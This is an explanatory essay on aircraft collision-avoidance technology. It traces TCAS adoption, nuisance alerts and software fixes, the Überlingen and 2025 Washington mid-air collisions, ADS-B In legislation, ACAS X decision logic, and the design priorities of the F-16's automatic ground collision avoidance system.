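Collisions were also rare enough for the FAA to rely on better radar control. The OTA counted only two involving large airliners in US airspace in the 15 years before its study, and no two airliners under full radar control had collided since 1965. The need for ground proximity warning was more obviously urgent because crashes into terrain were far more frequent.

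### A deadline that came too soon

Of the 70 people and organisations that commented on the FAA's proposal, 35 were concerned about the timetable and only one wanted it shortened. Most foreign commenters objected to the United States acting before countries had agreed on an international standard. The FAA replied that it could not set a later deadline for large airliners than the law allowed.

The airlines had grounds for their complaints. The second part of the OTA study, *Implementing TCAS* (1989), estimates that installation would take 500 to 1,000 hours of labour per aircraft and keep each one on the ground for about five days. Airlines would need about 1,000 more technicians, who were already hard to find. Large jets went in for heavy maintenance about once every four years, but airlines would have only two years to install the equipment once it was ready, so they would have to take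 about half the fleet out of service just to install it.

The OTA was more worried that airlines would wait until 1991 to take delivery and then equip most of the fleet in a few months. If the design had a serious flaw, they would discover it only after paying to install it on most of their aircraft. The OTA suggested equipping 15% to 30% of the fleet during 1990 and studying the results. In April 1990, the FAA adopted a phased schedule that required TCAS on 20% of the aircraft by the end of that year. By the original deadline, airlines had equipped 48% of the aircraft.

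### Unnecessary alerts and incomplete testing

United Airlines tried TCAS on two aircraft in 1988. In 2,066 flight hours, the crews received 68 resolution advisories, about one every 30 hours. United found the system highly desirable, provided that designers changed the software to prevent disruptive and unnecessary advisories.

The same complaint came up again on a much larger scale. In March 1992, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress, published *Users Differ in Views of Collision Avoidance System and Cite Problems*. Between June 1990 and October 1991, about 2,400 pilots and 1,700 controllers had answered FAA questionnaires. They described 359 cases of unnecessary advisories during normal procedures, 86 of pilots changing altitude by more than 1,000 feet, and 30 of aircraft abandoning an approach to land. When an FAA contractor checked 23 of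 the reported large altitude changes, only five had exceeded 1,000 feet.

Most of the alerts were nuisance alarms. TCAS could issue a traffic advisory when it projected that aircraft would pass within 1,200 feet vertically, but controllers could legally separate some aircraft by only 500 feet. It also had no access to controllers' instructions, so if an aircraft was climbing fast towards a level 1,000 feet below another, TCAS projected that it would keep climbing through that level. A software fault in one version also caused some false alarms by displaying aircraft that did not exist.

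The GAO traced part of the problem to how the FAA had tested the software. The agency had verified that TCAS did what its specifications required, but it had not checked with users that a key part of those specifications, the rules for avoiding a collision, suited real air traffic. Engineers had written these rules in a precise notation resembling a programming language. The notation helped three manufacturers build compatible equipment, but it made the rules hard for pilots and controllers to review.

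Flight tests revealed the unnecessary alerts before installation began. The FAA and the industry decided against further testing because the 1991 deadline was still in force. Instead, they allowed pilots to turn off resolution advisories (RAs) and keep only traffic advisories on final approach and in some other situations. This didn't solve the problem, since some airlines told their pilots to leave RAs on throughout the flight. Other pilots told the GAO that they switched TCAS off. The deadline got the equipment into aircraft, but it also discouraged tests that might have made pilots more willing to use it.

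By 1992, the FAA wanted to change the software at once. The changes would cut warning times at low altitude by about a fifth to a quarter, for example from 20 seconds to 15. Boeing and two of the three TCAS manufacturers wanted full validation first. The FAA's programme manager argued that delay was dangerous too, and pointed to a 1978 crash near Pensacola, Florida, in which the flight engineer had switched off the ground proximity warning. The GAO saw merit in both positions.

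### Pilots welcomed TCAS and controllers opposed it

Pilots complained about unnecessary alerts but mostly wanted to keep the system. The president of their main US union told Congress that they would "emphatically resist" efforts to make it less effective. The air traffic controllers' union wanted installation halted and pilots limited to traffic advisories until the problems were solved. Some controllers wanted the equipment disabled, according to Flight Safety Foundation (1992), which summarised an FAA and industry study of TCAS's introduction.

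The difference is understandable, because a pilot who climbed unnecessarily still had a device that might one day save the aircraft, while for a controller the same climb could send the aircraft towards a third one, often without warning. Mellone and Frank (1993), in *The U.S. Air Traffic Control System Wrestles with the Influence of TCAS*, examined 174 confidential incident reports that crews and controllers had submitted to NASA. The average altitude change was 628 feet, whereas the designers had expected 200 to 300. Some pilots wrongly thought that "climb" meant to the next standard level, 1,000 feet away. In 93 cases, the crew told the controller only after responding to the alert.

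About a quarter of the reports showed some conflict between pilots and controllers. According to the reports, TCAS prevented 52 near mid-air collisions but caused 22 losses of required separation. Because reporting was voluntary, these figures show what kinds of events were happening but not how often. Pilots were also far more likely to file reports. Mellone (1993), in *TCAS 2, Genie Out Of The Bottle?*, found that they had submitted about 93% of all the TCAS reports in the database.

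Poor training made the conflict worse. The NTSB noted in a March 1993 letter, *Safety Recommendation*, that airlines taught TCAS through classroom lessons and videos, with no requirement to practise in a simulator. The FAA had not trained controllers adequately before installation began.

The letter describes a case near Detroit on 29 March 1992, when the crew of a Northwest Airlines Boeing 757 were told by a controller to climb and then received a TCAS advisory to descend. The captain thought the controller's instruction took precedence and kept climbing. A Northwest DC-9 was also climbing, in response to its own TCAS advisory. The aircraft came within 0.3 miles of each other, closer than they would have been without TCAS. The NTSB recommended simulator training for pilots and annual briefings for controllers. It still supported the system and judged that the early problems were typical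 of new equipment.

### What the software revisions changed

Engineers revised the software several times to reduce unwanted alerts and correct a more dangerous fault:

- **Version 6.04**, available from late 1992, reduced the protected space around each aircraft and raised the height below which TCAS gave no RAs. Airlines did not have to install it.
- **Version 6.04a** added a correction for a fault that could leave two aircraft dangerously close even if both crews obeyed. The FAA required it by 30 December 1994.
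- **Version 7**, the first international version, filtered out more aircraft that would pass safely to one side, reduced radio interference further and let TCAS reverse its instructions when both aircraft were equipped.

Version 6.04 introduced a more flexible altitude threshold to reduce one type of false alarm. At Dallas–Fort Worth, arriving aircraft levelled off at 11,000 feet while departing aircraft climbed to 10,000, so TCAS repeatedly predicted collisions that were not going to happen. Researchers expected the change to remove about 80% of the false alarms from this kind of encounter. Drumm (1996) confirms in *Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation of TCAS II Logic Version 6.04a* that the new version greatly reduced nuisance alerts at Dallas.

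An incident near Seattle led to the fault's discovery. The crews of two aircraft, one climbing and one descending, intended to level off 1,000 feet apart. Each TCAS projected that the other aircraft would keep climbing or descending, and issued an instruction to cross the other's altitude. One crew followed the instruction, while the other levelled off as the controller had instructed. Simulations then showed that aircraft in this situation could pass less than 100 feet apart vertically even if both crews followed TCAS, partly because the software could display the wrong rate of climb or descent.

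Drumm's laboratory tested the corrected software, version 6.04a, in about two million simulated encounters based on recorded flights. It resolved every encounter of the Seattle type, but in four situations it produced more than twice as many near-collisions as the original software. The review group accepted this because real aircraft would seldom meet in those ways. The original fault had been in the software since airlines first used it, which supports the GAO's view that the FAA should have completed validation before installation.

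The revisions did not eliminate nuisance alarms. *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories* (Olszta and Olson, 2011) examined 36,689 RAs around five US metropolitan areas in 2008 and 2009. About two-thirds came from aircraft passing at the normal 500-foot separation, and another 7% from aircraft levelling off 1,000 feet apart. Most of these RAs required pilots only to keep or reduce their vertical speed. The designers had intended these alerts, since an aircraft 500 feet away could become dangerous if it suddenly climbed or descended.

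### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a DHL cargo Boeing 757 and a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was handling the traffic while a colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled part of his conflict-warning system. Both aircraft had TCAS version 7.

1. Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller noticed the danger and told the Tupolev crew to descend.
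2. Before he had finished, TCAS told the Tupolev crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend.
3. The DHL pilots obeyed TCAS and descended. The Tupolev pilots obeyed the controller and also descended.
4. The controller, who did not know about the RAs, repeated his instruction.
5. TCAS strengthened both commands, to "increase climb" on the Tupolev and "increase descent" on the 757.
6. About 35 seconds after the first RAs, the aircraft collided at 34,940 feet. All 71 people on board died, most of them children.

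The Tupolev crew's decision resembled the one near Detroit ten years earlier. German investigators found that international rules and airline manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory about what pilots should do when a TCAS instruction conflicted with a controller's. The crew had an urgent instruction from the controller responsible for their safety and no clear rule for choosing between it and the RA, so distrust of the machine alone does not explain their decision.

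TCAS might still have prevented the collision by reversing its commands, telling the DHL crew to climb and the Tupolev crew to descend. But Kuchar and Drumm explain that only the aircraft with the lower transponder address could start a reversal, and that was the Tupolev. Engineers had designed the reversal rules for pilots who obeyed, so the Tupolev's computer calculated as if its crew were climbing as ordered and predicted a safe separation until the last few seconds. Even if the DHL 757 could have started the reversal, another rule would probably have blocked it because the aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically.

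### New rules and a slow software correction

EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, sent a safety letter four months later. *Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2002) instructs pilots to follow the RA, tell the controller as soon as possible, and never manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. In 2003, ICAO changed its procedures to state explicitly that pilots must follow an RA even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Controllers must not try to change the flight path of an aircraft whose crew have reported an RA.

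The software took much longer to change. European researchers proposed removing the 100-foot restriction and having TCAS check whether the aircraft was moving as ordered. Monitoring in Europe identified ten events, including Überlingen, in which one aircraft moved against its RA and TCAS issued no reversal. From these, EUROCONTROL estimated that such events happened more than 50 times a year in Europe and could cause a collision about once every four years. The resulting version 7.1 also replaced the confusing instruction "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off". The European Union required it on existing aircraft by December 2015, more than 13 years after the collision.

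### Do pilots follow the instructions?

Radar data from Boston show how far pilots' responses differed from the designers' assumptions. Between June 2005 and January 2006, Kuchar and Drumm's laboratory recorded 1,725 RAs in roughly 200,000 flight hours, or one every 116 hours. They compared pilots' responses to climb RAs with the response the software expected:

| Response to a climb RA | Share |
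|---|---|
| Began within 5 seconds and reached 1,500 feet per minute | 13% |
| Right direction, but slower or weaker | 63% |
| Opposite direction | 24% |

Some of the opposite responses were probably reasonable. In good weather, a US controller can let pilots keep clear of another aircraft by sight, for instance when landing on one of Boston's parallel runways. TCAS has no information about this arrangement. A pilot who can see the other aircraft and keeps descending towards the runway may be safe, but the data will still show a disobeyed climb RA.

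A pilot who goes against a TCAS resolution advisory (RA) may be watching the wrong aircraft, or may not see that the right one has started to maneuver. Flying opposite to the RA also defeats the coordination between the two aircraft's TCAS units, as happened at Überlingen. Staying level is usually safer, because the other crew can still create separation by following their own RA.

RAs are much rarer in European airspace. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's going on up there?*, found one every 6,567 flight hours in the busiest part of the continent, though this is not directly comparable with the Boston rate, which covers only the area around an airport. At the European rate, a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would get an RA about once every nine years. That gives the pilot little chance to learn from experience, and the training may be forgotten.

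Even there, most RAs do not precede a collision. Kuchar and Drumm put the worldwide rate at about one mid-air collision per 100 million flight hours. If that rate would be ten times higher without TCAS, very roughly one European RA in 1,500 would prevent a collision. A pilot who disobeyed one of the other 1,499 would usually see no harm from it.

The most detailed recent study, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), examined 1,176 RAs from 12 months of European radar data. It measured compliance in two ways. The strict method required the aircraft to reach the specified vertical speed, while the lenient one allowed for reaction time and normal acceleration. After 8 seconds, pilots had followed 38% of RAs by the strict method and 55% by the lenient one. For climb and descend RAs, which require the largest changes, compliance never exceeded 33%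 by either method.

The strict method also classed 34% of first RAs as flown in the opposite direction. That figure attracted much attention, but Michalski and Drozdowski later thought it was probably too high. The lenient method classed about 5% of responses to climb and descend RAs as opposite and about 40% as correct in direction but too weak. Weak responses are less alarming, but they still reduced the separation between aircraft.

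Pilots report fewer failures than the radar data show. EUROCONTROL and IATA, the airlines' association, surveyed 3,800 pilots in 95 countries. Their leaflet *TCAS RA not followed* states that pilots did not follow 15% of RAs, but a fuller summary, *TCAS RA Survey*, gives about 11%. The 15% seems to be the share of pilots with RA experience who had been involved in an event where an RA was not followed. Seeing or avoiding the other aircraft was the reason in 45% of cases. The survey and the radar data could be consistent, because pilots may not realise that a response was too slow or too weak.

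Few crews now fly with RAs switched off. In two weeks of European data, only 0.6% of 122,068 airline flights spent more than five minutes above 10,000 feet with RAs off, and 1.4% had no working TCAS. Controllers' attitudes have changed too. In *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, the international controllers' federation, IFATCA, joined its pilots' counterpart in urging crews to follow RAs correctly. The weakest stage of adoption is therefore the last, when a crew has a few seconds to respond to an RA.

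### Letting the autopilot respond

Airbus's solution on its A380 and A350 is to let the autopilot climb or descend as the RA requires, without any action by the pilots, as 50SKYSHADES's *Risks from in flight pilot error persist* reports. Airbus introduced this partly because it feared that crews would respond slowly or incorrectly. If the autopilot is off, a guidance display shows pilots how to fly the manoeuvre themselves.

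This makes TCAS almost an intervening system, although pilots can still disconnect the autopilot. It should remove much of the delay, but the aircraft will also respond more reliably to unnecessary RAs. Airbus therefore offers a second function, TCAS Alert Prevention, to reduce their number. If a traffic advisory occurs as the aircraft approaches its assigned altitude, the autopilot slows the climb or descent earlier, so that TCAS is less likely to predict a collision. ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS, aims to reduce unwanted alerts by changing the collision-avoidance logic.

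## Cockpit traffic alerts after the 2025 Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. According to The Air Current, an aviation news site, it was the first mid-air collision involving a US airliner since the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) became compulsory in 1993. The jet's TCAS was working, but it does not tell pilots to climb or descend when they are as close to the ground as the jet was.

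Congress has argued since then about requiring a different safeguard, which would show pilots nearby traffic and warn them earlier. Committee leaders announced a final deal on 7 December 2026, but Congress had not passed it by the next day.

### How the collision happened

The jet was approaching from the south when the tower controller asked its crew to switch to another runway, number 33, which meant circling to line up with it. The Black Hawk was flying down the river on a published helicopter route that passed close to that approach. Its pilot was taking an annual check flight with night vision goggles. The NTSB's chair, Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, set out the sequence for Congress:

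1. About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about a jet "circling" to runway 33. Because of poor radio reception, they did not hear that word.
2. The instructor replied that he had the jet in sight and would keep clear of it visually. Five aircraft were approaching from the south in the dark. The NTSB thought he had probably got into the habit of giving this answer before he had found the traffic.
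3. Roughly 26 seconds before the collision, a conflict alert went off in the tower. Six seconds later, the controller asked whether the crew could see the jet, then told them to pass behind it. Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds and blocked the words "pass behind that".
4. The jet's crew saw the helicopter about one second before impact. The helicopter crew never realised they were about to collide.

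AIN's *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Midair Collision* (2026) reported that the NTSB's probable cause begins with the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to a runway approach. The board also criticised controllers for relying on pilots to see and avoid each other. An aircraft on a collision course is hard to notice because it hardly moves across the windscreen. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy cites a model in which pilots closing at 120 knots in daylight don't reach an 85% chance of seeing the other aircraft until 12 seconds before impact.

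### What the existing alerts did

The tower's alert was one of many that evening, and investigators could hear such alerts behind 18 of the controller's transmissions in the last half hour. Research that Homendy cites estimated that 81% to 87% of 607 such alerts across the United States were nuisance alarms. The system also presents every alert in the same way, however serious the conflict. This controller responded fairly quickly, so it is hard to blame the outcome on his ignoring the alarm. But he first repeated a question the crew had already answered, and they gave the same answer.

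The jet's TCAS gave a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision. Pilots learn not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, and no resolution advisory followed. The aircraft collided at 278 feet, and Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, explains that TCAS withholds all resolution advisories below 1,100 feet above the ground in a climb and below 900 feet in a descent.

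The designers chose those heights to limit nuisance alarms. Near an airport, TCAS might order a crew to avoid an aircraft on a parallel approach. It might also order them to avoid one waiting on the ground, because early transponders could not distinguish it from one in the air. Transponders have since improved, but nobody has lowered the limits. TCAS therefore misses every low-altitude conflict by design, although The Air Current notes that the risk of a mid-air collision is highest around airports.

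The Black Hawk, like most helicopters, had no collision avoidance system at all.

### Broadcasting a position and receiving one

An aircraft with Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B) Out broadcasts its altitude, speed and GPS position at least once a second. ADS-B In receives these broadcasts and shows the crew the other aircraft on a display, and software can add spoken warnings.

The FAA has required ADS-B Out in most controlled airspace since January 2020. It wanted controllers to track aircraft more precisely than radar allows, which is possible only if every aircraft broadcasts its position. ADS-B In mainly helps the crews that have it. The FAA did not require it when it wrote the rule in 2010 because it considered the standards for cockpit equipment too immature and the benefits too uncertain.

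The NTSB has repeatedly recommended ADS-B In since 2008. After the Washington collision, it asked for ADS-B In wherever the FAA requires ADS-B Out, according to AvBrief's *NTSB Final Report on DCA Collision Drops*. The board's investigators had simulated the accident with ADS-B In on both aircraft and found that the jet's crew would have received an alert 59 seconds before the collision, about 40 seconds earlier than the TCAS alert they received. The helicopter crew would have received an alert 48 seconds before the collision.

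ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026) reports that Homendy has said this would have prevented the collision. She is probably right, though it depends on the kind of equipment. The Air Current reports that the helicopter crew are believed to have had tablets showing ADS-B In traffic, and that the Army had trained them not to look at these while flying low. A silent display would therefore have helped them little. A spoken alert would have been more likely to help, but the crew had already told the controller they could see the jet, and they might have assumed the alert was about the aircraft they were watching. The NTSB wants alerts that give the location of the traffic, such as "Traffic, two o'clock, high, two miles, descending".

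ADS-B In also works best when the other aircraft is broadcasting its position, and the Black Hawk was not. Army rules allowed its crew to fly with ADS-B Out switched off for security, and investigators found that it would not have worked even if switched on. Ground stations can relay the radar position of an aircraft that isn't broadcasting, but less often and less precisely than a direct broadcast.

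The first collision avoidance systems failed because of much the same problem, since they protected an aircraft only from others with the same equipment. The 2020 rule largely solved it for ADS-B In, because an airline's pilots can now see nearly all the civil traffic around them as soon as the airline installs a receiver. Military aircraft that don't broadcast are the main gap.

### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

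ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS, uses ADS-B In as well as transponder replies. Instead of applying fixed rules to a straight-line projection, as TCAS does, it allows for the possibility that the other aircraft will change its climb or descent at any moment, and compares the expected cost of each possible response:

1. During development, engineers assign a very large cost to a collision and much smaller ones to an alert, a strong manoeuvre or a reversed instruction.
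2. A computer works backwards from the moment when the aircraft would meet. For each combination of height difference, vertical speeds and time remaining, it calculates the expected cost of every advisory, including giving none yet.
3. The aircraft carries the results as tables.
4. In flight, the system estimates where both aircraft are, allows for its own uncertainty, looks up the costs and picks the lowest.

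Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collision costs 10,000 points and an RA costs 10. If waiting another second leaves a 0.05% chance of a collision and an RA now would reduce it to 0.01%, the RA saves 4 points on average. That is less than it costs, so the system waits. If the chances are 0.5% and 0.1%, the RA saves 40 points and the crew hear it. In general, the system gives an RA when

*C* × (*p*₁ − *p*₂) > *A*,

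where *C* is the cost of a collision, *A* is the cost of an alert, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the chances of a collision without and with an immediate RA. Raising *A* reduces nuisance alarms and increases risk, so designers still face the old trade-off, but they now have to state the price they put on an unnecessary alert.

ACAS X produces fewer nuisance alerts than TCAS and reduces the risk of collision further, because it has better data and a more realistic model of what aircraft do. The Air Current reports 65% fewer nuisance alerts and a 20% lower risk of collision for the airliner version, ACAS Xa. It also cites an FAA estimate that pilots now comply with 65% of climb resolution advisories (RAs) and 70% of descend RAs. That is about twice the compliance that Michalski and Drozdowski found in European radar data, presumably because the FAA used a looser definition of compliance.

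The improvement near the ground is smaller, because ACAS Xa has the same height limits as TCAS. In the NTSB's simulation of the Washington accident, it gave a traffic advisory only 8 seconds earlier than TCAS and still gave no RA. When investigators lowered the limit to 300 feet, the risk of a near-collision fell by more than 90%. The jet was below 300 feet when it was hit, but at a normal rate of descent it would have been above that height until about two seconds before the collision. Experts at the NTSB's hearing generally thought ACAS Xa could recognise real threats at low altitude, but they were less sure that an aircraft about to land could climb or descend quickly enough to follow an RA.

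A helicopter version, ACAS Xr, treats the ground as another aircraft to avoid, so it can give instructions, including turns, at low altitude. Wagner reports that equipping only the Black Hawk with a developmental version more than halved the risk in simulations. According to The Air Current, the helicopter's crew would have had a traffic alert 73 seconds before impact. But in spring 2026 the standards for ACAS Xr were unfinished. The FAA had approved a standard for ACAS Xa in 2020 but had yet to certify a commercial product.

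### The ROTOR and ALERT bills

The Senate passed the ROTOR Act unanimously in December 2025. The House voted on it on 24 February 2026 under a fast procedure that needs a two-thirds majority, and it fell one vote short, 264 to 133. Almost all Democrats supported it, while Republicans voted 132 to 77 against it, according to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026). In April the House passed its own ALERT Act, which was meant to address all 50 of the NTSB's recommendations but was less strict about ADS-B In. Negotiators then spent months combining the two bills.

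| | ROTOR (Senate) | ALERT (House, as drafted in March 2026) | Deal of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs ADS-B In | Nearly all civil and military aircraft that need ADS-B Out, by the end of 2031 | Civil turbine aircraft that need ADS-B Out, other civil aircraft near busy airports, and civil helicopters near the busiest | Civil and military aircraft that need ADS-B Out, with some exclusions, by the end of 2031 |
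| Military flights without ADS-B Out | Sensitive missions only | No new limits | Special missions only, with yearly reviews |
| Collision avoidance | FAA roadmap for ACAS X | ACAS X on some aircraft, and a study of RAs at lower heights | FAA plan for ACAS X |

Under the deal, larger passenger aircraft would need a built-in cockpit system with visual and audible alerts. Some operators of existing aircraft could get up to two more years to install it, according to IANS's *US lawmakers reach aviation safety deal* (2026). Daleo's *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation* (2026) reports that certain other aircraft could use portable receivers. The FAA would have a year to propose the detailed rule.

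The committees expected to attach the deal to a year-end spending package. No US law requires ADS-B In until the deal passes. If this Congress ends without passing it, the next one must start again.

The NTSB and the victims' families supported the Senate bill, and the families repeatedly lobbied for it at the Capitol. At a June hearing, described in Ryan's *Senate Hearing Focuses On ADS-B In Mandate* (2026), the airline pilots' union asked for displays in the pilot's normal field of view. The airlines' association also favoured wider use of ADS-B In, but warned about the time needed to certify, manufacture and install it. Manufacturers of private and business aircraft wanted a rule that specifies what the equipment must do and leaves the choice of equipment open. Many private pilots already see traffic on an iPad through a portable receiver that costs a few hundred dollars.

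The military had the most to lose from broadcasting, because anyone with a flight-tracking app can follow an aircraft that broadcasts ADS-B Out, a mostly unencrypted signal. A 2018 agreement with the FAA let certain military aircraft fly without broadcasting, and Congress then wrote an exemption into law. The Black Hawk in the collision was on a training flight, which made the security argument hard to defend. The Army's investigation, published in October 2026, recommended ADS-B In receivers for all flights over dense urban areas and ADS-B Out around Washington and the busiest airports. By then the Army had begun checking the settings on all 3,585 of its helicopters.

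### Which obstacle matters most

The military exemption has probably been the hardest obstacle to adopting ADS-B In since the collision. Lawmakers had settled the civil terms by 18 November, when *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reported that they were still negotiating the military ones. Cost was easier to address because portable receivers are cheap and airlines could be given more time. It had been a bigger obstacle before 2025, when US airliners had gone three decades without a mid-air collision and the FAA saw little reason to impose the expense.

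If the deal becomes law, the main constraint will be how quickly the FAA can certify equipment and workshops can install it. The deadline would come almost seven years after the Washington collision, slightly less than the time between the Cerritos collision and the final TCAS deadline. Procedures have changed much faster. According to Funk (2026), *Families of the 67 who died in last year's midair collision*, the FAA has already separated helicopters from airliners around Reagan airport and stopped controllers from relying only on pilots to see and avoid each other.

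ACAS X faces a different obstacle, its unfinished standards. Lowering the height limit or adding spoken directions would mean revising the ACAS Xa standard, and airlines have little reason to buy a version that may soon be out of date. It is also expensive. The Air Current puts the price of such systems at ten or more times that of equipment that only shows traffic or gives traffic alerts, because pilots must obey an RA, so regulators demand much stronger evidence that it is right.

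Pilots' distrust has played little part in the dispute, because the airline pilots' union is asking for the equipment. It could become a problem once the equipment is in use. The subcommittee's chairman said when announcing the June hearing that there had been 15,000 close calls near Reagan airport in three years, or about 14 a day. If each had triggered an alert, there would have been about 15,000 alerts for one collision. Crews would have welcomed some of them, but many would have been about aircraft they could already see.

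## Automatic ground collision avoidance: how it was designed not to disturb pilots

Terrain warnings and TCAS usually leave the escape maneuver to the crew, who may respond late, weakly or not at all. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) flies the maneuver itself. When an F-16 fighter is about to hit the ground, the system rolls it upright, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot a few seconds later. F-16 squadrons began using it in 2014, after 30 years of development.

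Fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose, and an unwanted automatic pull-up could ruin an attack or expose the aircraft to enemy radar. The engineers therefore ranked staying out of the pilot's way above preventing crashes. They also ran flight tests to find out how late the system had to step in for pilots not to consider it interference.

### Why warnings failed in fighters

Map-based terrain warnings nearly ended controlled flight into terrain (CFIT) among US airlines, but not in fighter aircraft. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) cites a 2005–06 Pentagon study which found that the CFIT rate had not changed despite numerous ground warning systems.

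Some of the pilots in these accidents were unconscious. A hard turn drains blood from the head, and if the pilot passes out, the nose eventually drops and the aircraft accelerates towards the ground. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning light or voice. In *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, Thuloweit describes a meeting between test crews and an allied trainee who had survived such a blackout in an F-16.

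Other pilots are awake but wrong about which way is up. Suppose a pilot flying at night has rolled 120 degrees without noticing. If a voice calls "pull up" and the pilot obeys at once, the nose goes further down, because the aircraft is more than halfway to being upside down. The pilot has to recognise the mistake within a second or two and roll upright before pulling up.

Earlier warnings don't work well either. An airliner's terrain system can warn about 60 seconds before impact, but a fighter at 540 knots covers 9 nautical miles in that time. A pilot weaving through mountains nearly always has higher ground within 9 miles, so the alarm would sound almost constantly.

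### How Auto-GCAS works

The system repeats the same calculation throughout the flight:

1. It uses satellite and inertial navigation to place the aircraft on a digital terrain map.
2. It scans the part of the map that the aircraft could reach from its present manoeuvre and reduces it to a simple profile of the ground ahead.
3. It simulates a recovery starting now, allowing for speed, fuel, and the weight and drag of any weapons.
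4. It compares the simulated path with the ground profile and works out how much time is left before a recovery would fail.
5. When that time has almost run out, the autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.
6. Once the aircraft is heading clear of the terrain, the system returns control to the pilot.

An Aviation Week journalist flew in the back seat of the test aircraft in 1998 and described the experience in *Ground Collision Avoidance System*. Five seconds before a recovery, two chevrons appeared at the sides of the head-up display, the glass screen in front of the pilot, and moved together until their points touched. Then a voice called "Fly-up! Fly-up!" and the aircraft rolled at up to 180 degrees per second, faster at the start than any pilot could have commanded. If the aircraft was upside down with its nose low, it first pushed the nose towards the sky, lifting the crew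 against their straps. The voice said "You got it!" when the danger had passed.

The recoveries were violent. During a recovery that the pilot triggered himself, a data cartridge larger than a videocassette broke out of its storage case, hit the canopy and flew towards the back seat. Mark Skoog, who directed the tests, told the journalist that pilots would bang their heads against the canopy, but he saw no reason to make the recoveries gentle when the system's only purpose was to prevent a crash.

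The test team first let pilots override the automatic recovery at any time, because pilots insisted on having final authority. The team changed its mind after tests showed that moving the stick the wrong way for 0.3 seconds could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet. In the 1998 version, pilots could pull harder during a recovery but could not roll or yaw the aircraft. They could still cancel the whole recovery by pressing a switch on the stick or pushing the stick forward with 19 pounds of force.

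The system also went into standby when the pilot lowered the landing gear, opened the refuelling door or selected the alternate flaps. This kept it from interfering with a normal landing but left the aircraft unprotected during final approach. TCAS designers made a similar choice when they withheld climb and descend instructions near the ground.

### Why preventing the crash comes third

Niedober and colleagues list the design requirements in order of priority:

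1. Do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft.
2. Do not impede the mission.
3. Avoid collisions with the ground.

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Swihart, Barfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the same reasoning and places preventing nuisances above recovering the aircraft, even though recovery is the system's whole purpose. A pilot may fly an entire career without needing a rescue, and on all those flights the system can only interfere.

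Interference also leads to deaths indirectly, because pilots can switch the system off. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one design prevents 98% of crashes when it is on, but annoys pilots so much that they use it on only half their flights. It would prevent 49 out of 100 crashes. A design that intervenes less readily and prevents only 90% of crashes, but stays on all the time, would prevent 90. The first design would have to be on for about 92% of flights to match it.

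The case for putting harm first is simpler, since a system that can fly an aircraft away from the ground can also fly it into something. Three engineers studying a version for light aircraft, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap*, drew this lesson from the 737 MAX. They argue that showing that a system prevents collisions is not enough, because regulators also need to count the collisions it might cause. They use a measure called the risk ratio:

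risk ratio = (crashes it cannot prevent + crashes it tries but fails to prevent + crashes it causes) / crashes that would happen without it.

If 100 crashes would happen without the system, and the system cannot prevent 5 of them, fails in another 5 and causes 2 new ones, then 12 crashes happen instead of 100 and the risk ratio is 0.12. Any ratio below 1 is an improvement. But regulators and pilots are unlikely to treat the 2 crashes the system causes like the 10 it fails to prevent, because the people in those 2 aircraft were in no danger until the system acted.

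LeClair and colleagues propose limits that reflect this difference, using figures from the FAA's guidance on TCAS. They would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance per flight hour that the system fails to clear the terrain, but would allow a mistaken activation that creates a risk of collision at most once in 10,000 hours near airports and once in 100,000 hours in cruise.

Even those limits may be too high. The FAA's baseline for fatal accidents from all causes in US general aviation was 0.98 per 100,000 hours. If every mistaken activation at the cruise limit ended in a crash, the system would roughly double the death toll. The proposal depends on pilots noticing and correcting nearly all mistaken activations. LeClair and colleagues think this is likely in clear daylight, but in cloud a pilot would first have to check other instruments to find out whether the activation was wrong.

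A system that never did anything would satisfy the first two requirements, so the ranking makes sense only alongside a demanding target for the third. For Auto-GCAS, that target was to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of accident that had happened in the past.

### Measuring the nuisance budget

The Auto-GCAS team used time to define a nuisance. Engineers had previously tried to use height above the ground, but height alone is a poor measure because 500 feet is ample for a fighter in level flight over a desert and far too little for one in a steep dive.

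Test pilots flew towards terrain at different speeds and angles and started a recovery when they reached the limit of their own comfort. They rated their anxiety at that moment, and engineers used the ratings to tell whether the pilots had acted earlier or later than they meant to. According to Swihart and colleagues, the pilot in the test aircraft squeezed a trigger and the autopilot flew the pull-up, so his choice of moment did not depend on how well he then flew.

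Niedober and colleagues date these flights to 1997, but they cite a 1996 report for the results, so at least some of the work was probably done earlier.

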